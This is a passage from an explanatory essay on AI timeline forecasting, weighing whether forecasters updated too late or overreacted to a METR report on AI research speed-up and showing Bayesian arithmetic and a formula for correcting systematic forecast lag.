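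Zvi also worries that some people have gone too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Those who moved furthest relied heavily on one report, and METR's own plausible range for the speed-up was wide. The public could not see its best evidence. Lifland and colleagues published within five days and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

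According to Zvi's account of Patel's interview with Paul Christiano, Patel raised another doubt by asking why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. Revenue lags behind new abilities, so a slow quarter or two is weak evidence. Slow revenue growth through 2027 would be stronger evidence if benchmark scores kept rising at the faster rate, since the benchmarks might have stopped measuring what customers need.

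A revision can be both late and too large. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027, when the evidence already public in August justified 30%. If METR's report then has a likelihood ratio of 2, it should raise the forecast from 30% to 46%. If the forecaster instead jumps from 20% to 60%, 10 percentage points of the change are an overdue correction, 16 are a proper response to the report, and 14 are an overreaction.

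The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the AI Futures Project's revised forecasts. Its members now say that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, which might mean a probability of 55%. In August, Kokotajlo's median for a SAR was the end of 2028 and Lifland's was around 2030, so suppose they gave probabilities of 30% and 20% to one arriving by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo would then have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3, and Lifland about 5. If the report alone had a ratio of 3, it would justify Kokotajlo's change but raise Lifland only to 43%. Lifland would need other evidence to reach 55%, or would have to say that 20% had been too low in August.

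On balance, the case that forecasters were late is stronger than the case that they overreacted. Several signs of faster progress were public by the summer, and Patel's example shows that an outsider could respond to them before METR published. The case for overreaction applies mainly to people who now treat 2027 as settled. Whoever is right, Zvi advises against plans that need more time than 2027 might allow and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

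### Correcting for a lag

Someone who finds that their forecasts have been too slow could make them worse by moving every date a year earlier. The AI Futures Project's history shows the same risk in the other direction. Over the year to January 2026, all of Kokotajlo's changes were towards later dates. If he had concluded that he was always too slow to lengthen his timelines and added another year to be safe, he would have made his forecast worse, because his next three changes were all towards earlier dates.

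A better approach is to find and fix the cause of the errors. Todd's forecasts were too low because he split the difference between two trends and misread low scores. Once he had corrected both habits, his old misses were no longer a good guide to the errors in his new forecasts, and adding a year's correction would have counted the same mistakes twice. Similarly, if the newest scores are four months out of date, the forecaster should extend the trend by four months and make no further allowance for the delay.

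Sometimes the cause isn't clear. The forecaster can then apply part of the past error as a correction, and the right part depends on how many separate lessons the record contains. If *e* is the average past error, *s* is how much the errors vary from question to question, *n* is the number of independent questions, and *b* is the size of lasting bias that seemed plausible beforehand, then

correction = *e* × *b*²/(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

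Suppose that events came 12 months sooner than forecast on average, that the errors typically varied by 12 months, and that a lasting bias of about 6 months seemed plausible. With ten independent questions, the forecaster should make new dates nearly nine months earlier. But if all ten questions depended on the same trend in AI capabilities, they might provide only as much evidence as two independent questions, and the correction would be four months.

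Forecasters can correct other people's predictions in a similar way. Todd found that when company leaders expected something within six months, it took one to three times as long. An Anthropic employee told Patel "nine months" in October 2026, and applying Todd's rule to that prediction gives a range from July 2027 to January 2029. The rule may not hold for predictions longer than six months or for ordinary staff, but using it is better than accepting the claim as it stands or ignoring it.

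A fixed schedule helps with lags caused by inattention. The AI Futures Project planned to revise every quarter, but its second update of 2026 came four and a half months after the first because the group was busy with other publications. Small changes are the easiest to postpone because none seems urgent on its own. At each scheduled revision, the forecaster should work the number out again from the evidence instead of asking whether the old one still feels right. Forecasters shouldn't wait for the next scheduled date when they have strong evidence, and the November update was right to come out early.

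Finally, a forecaster can get feedback sooner by adding related questions that resolve earlier than the main one. Someone forecasting a SAR might also predict the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index three months from now, or the success rate OpenAI will next report for its agents on four-hour research tasks. If a correction has worked, results should land above these forecasts about as often as below them. It takes more than a few results to tell, because even with no bias, at least six of eight independent results will fall on the same side 29% of the time.
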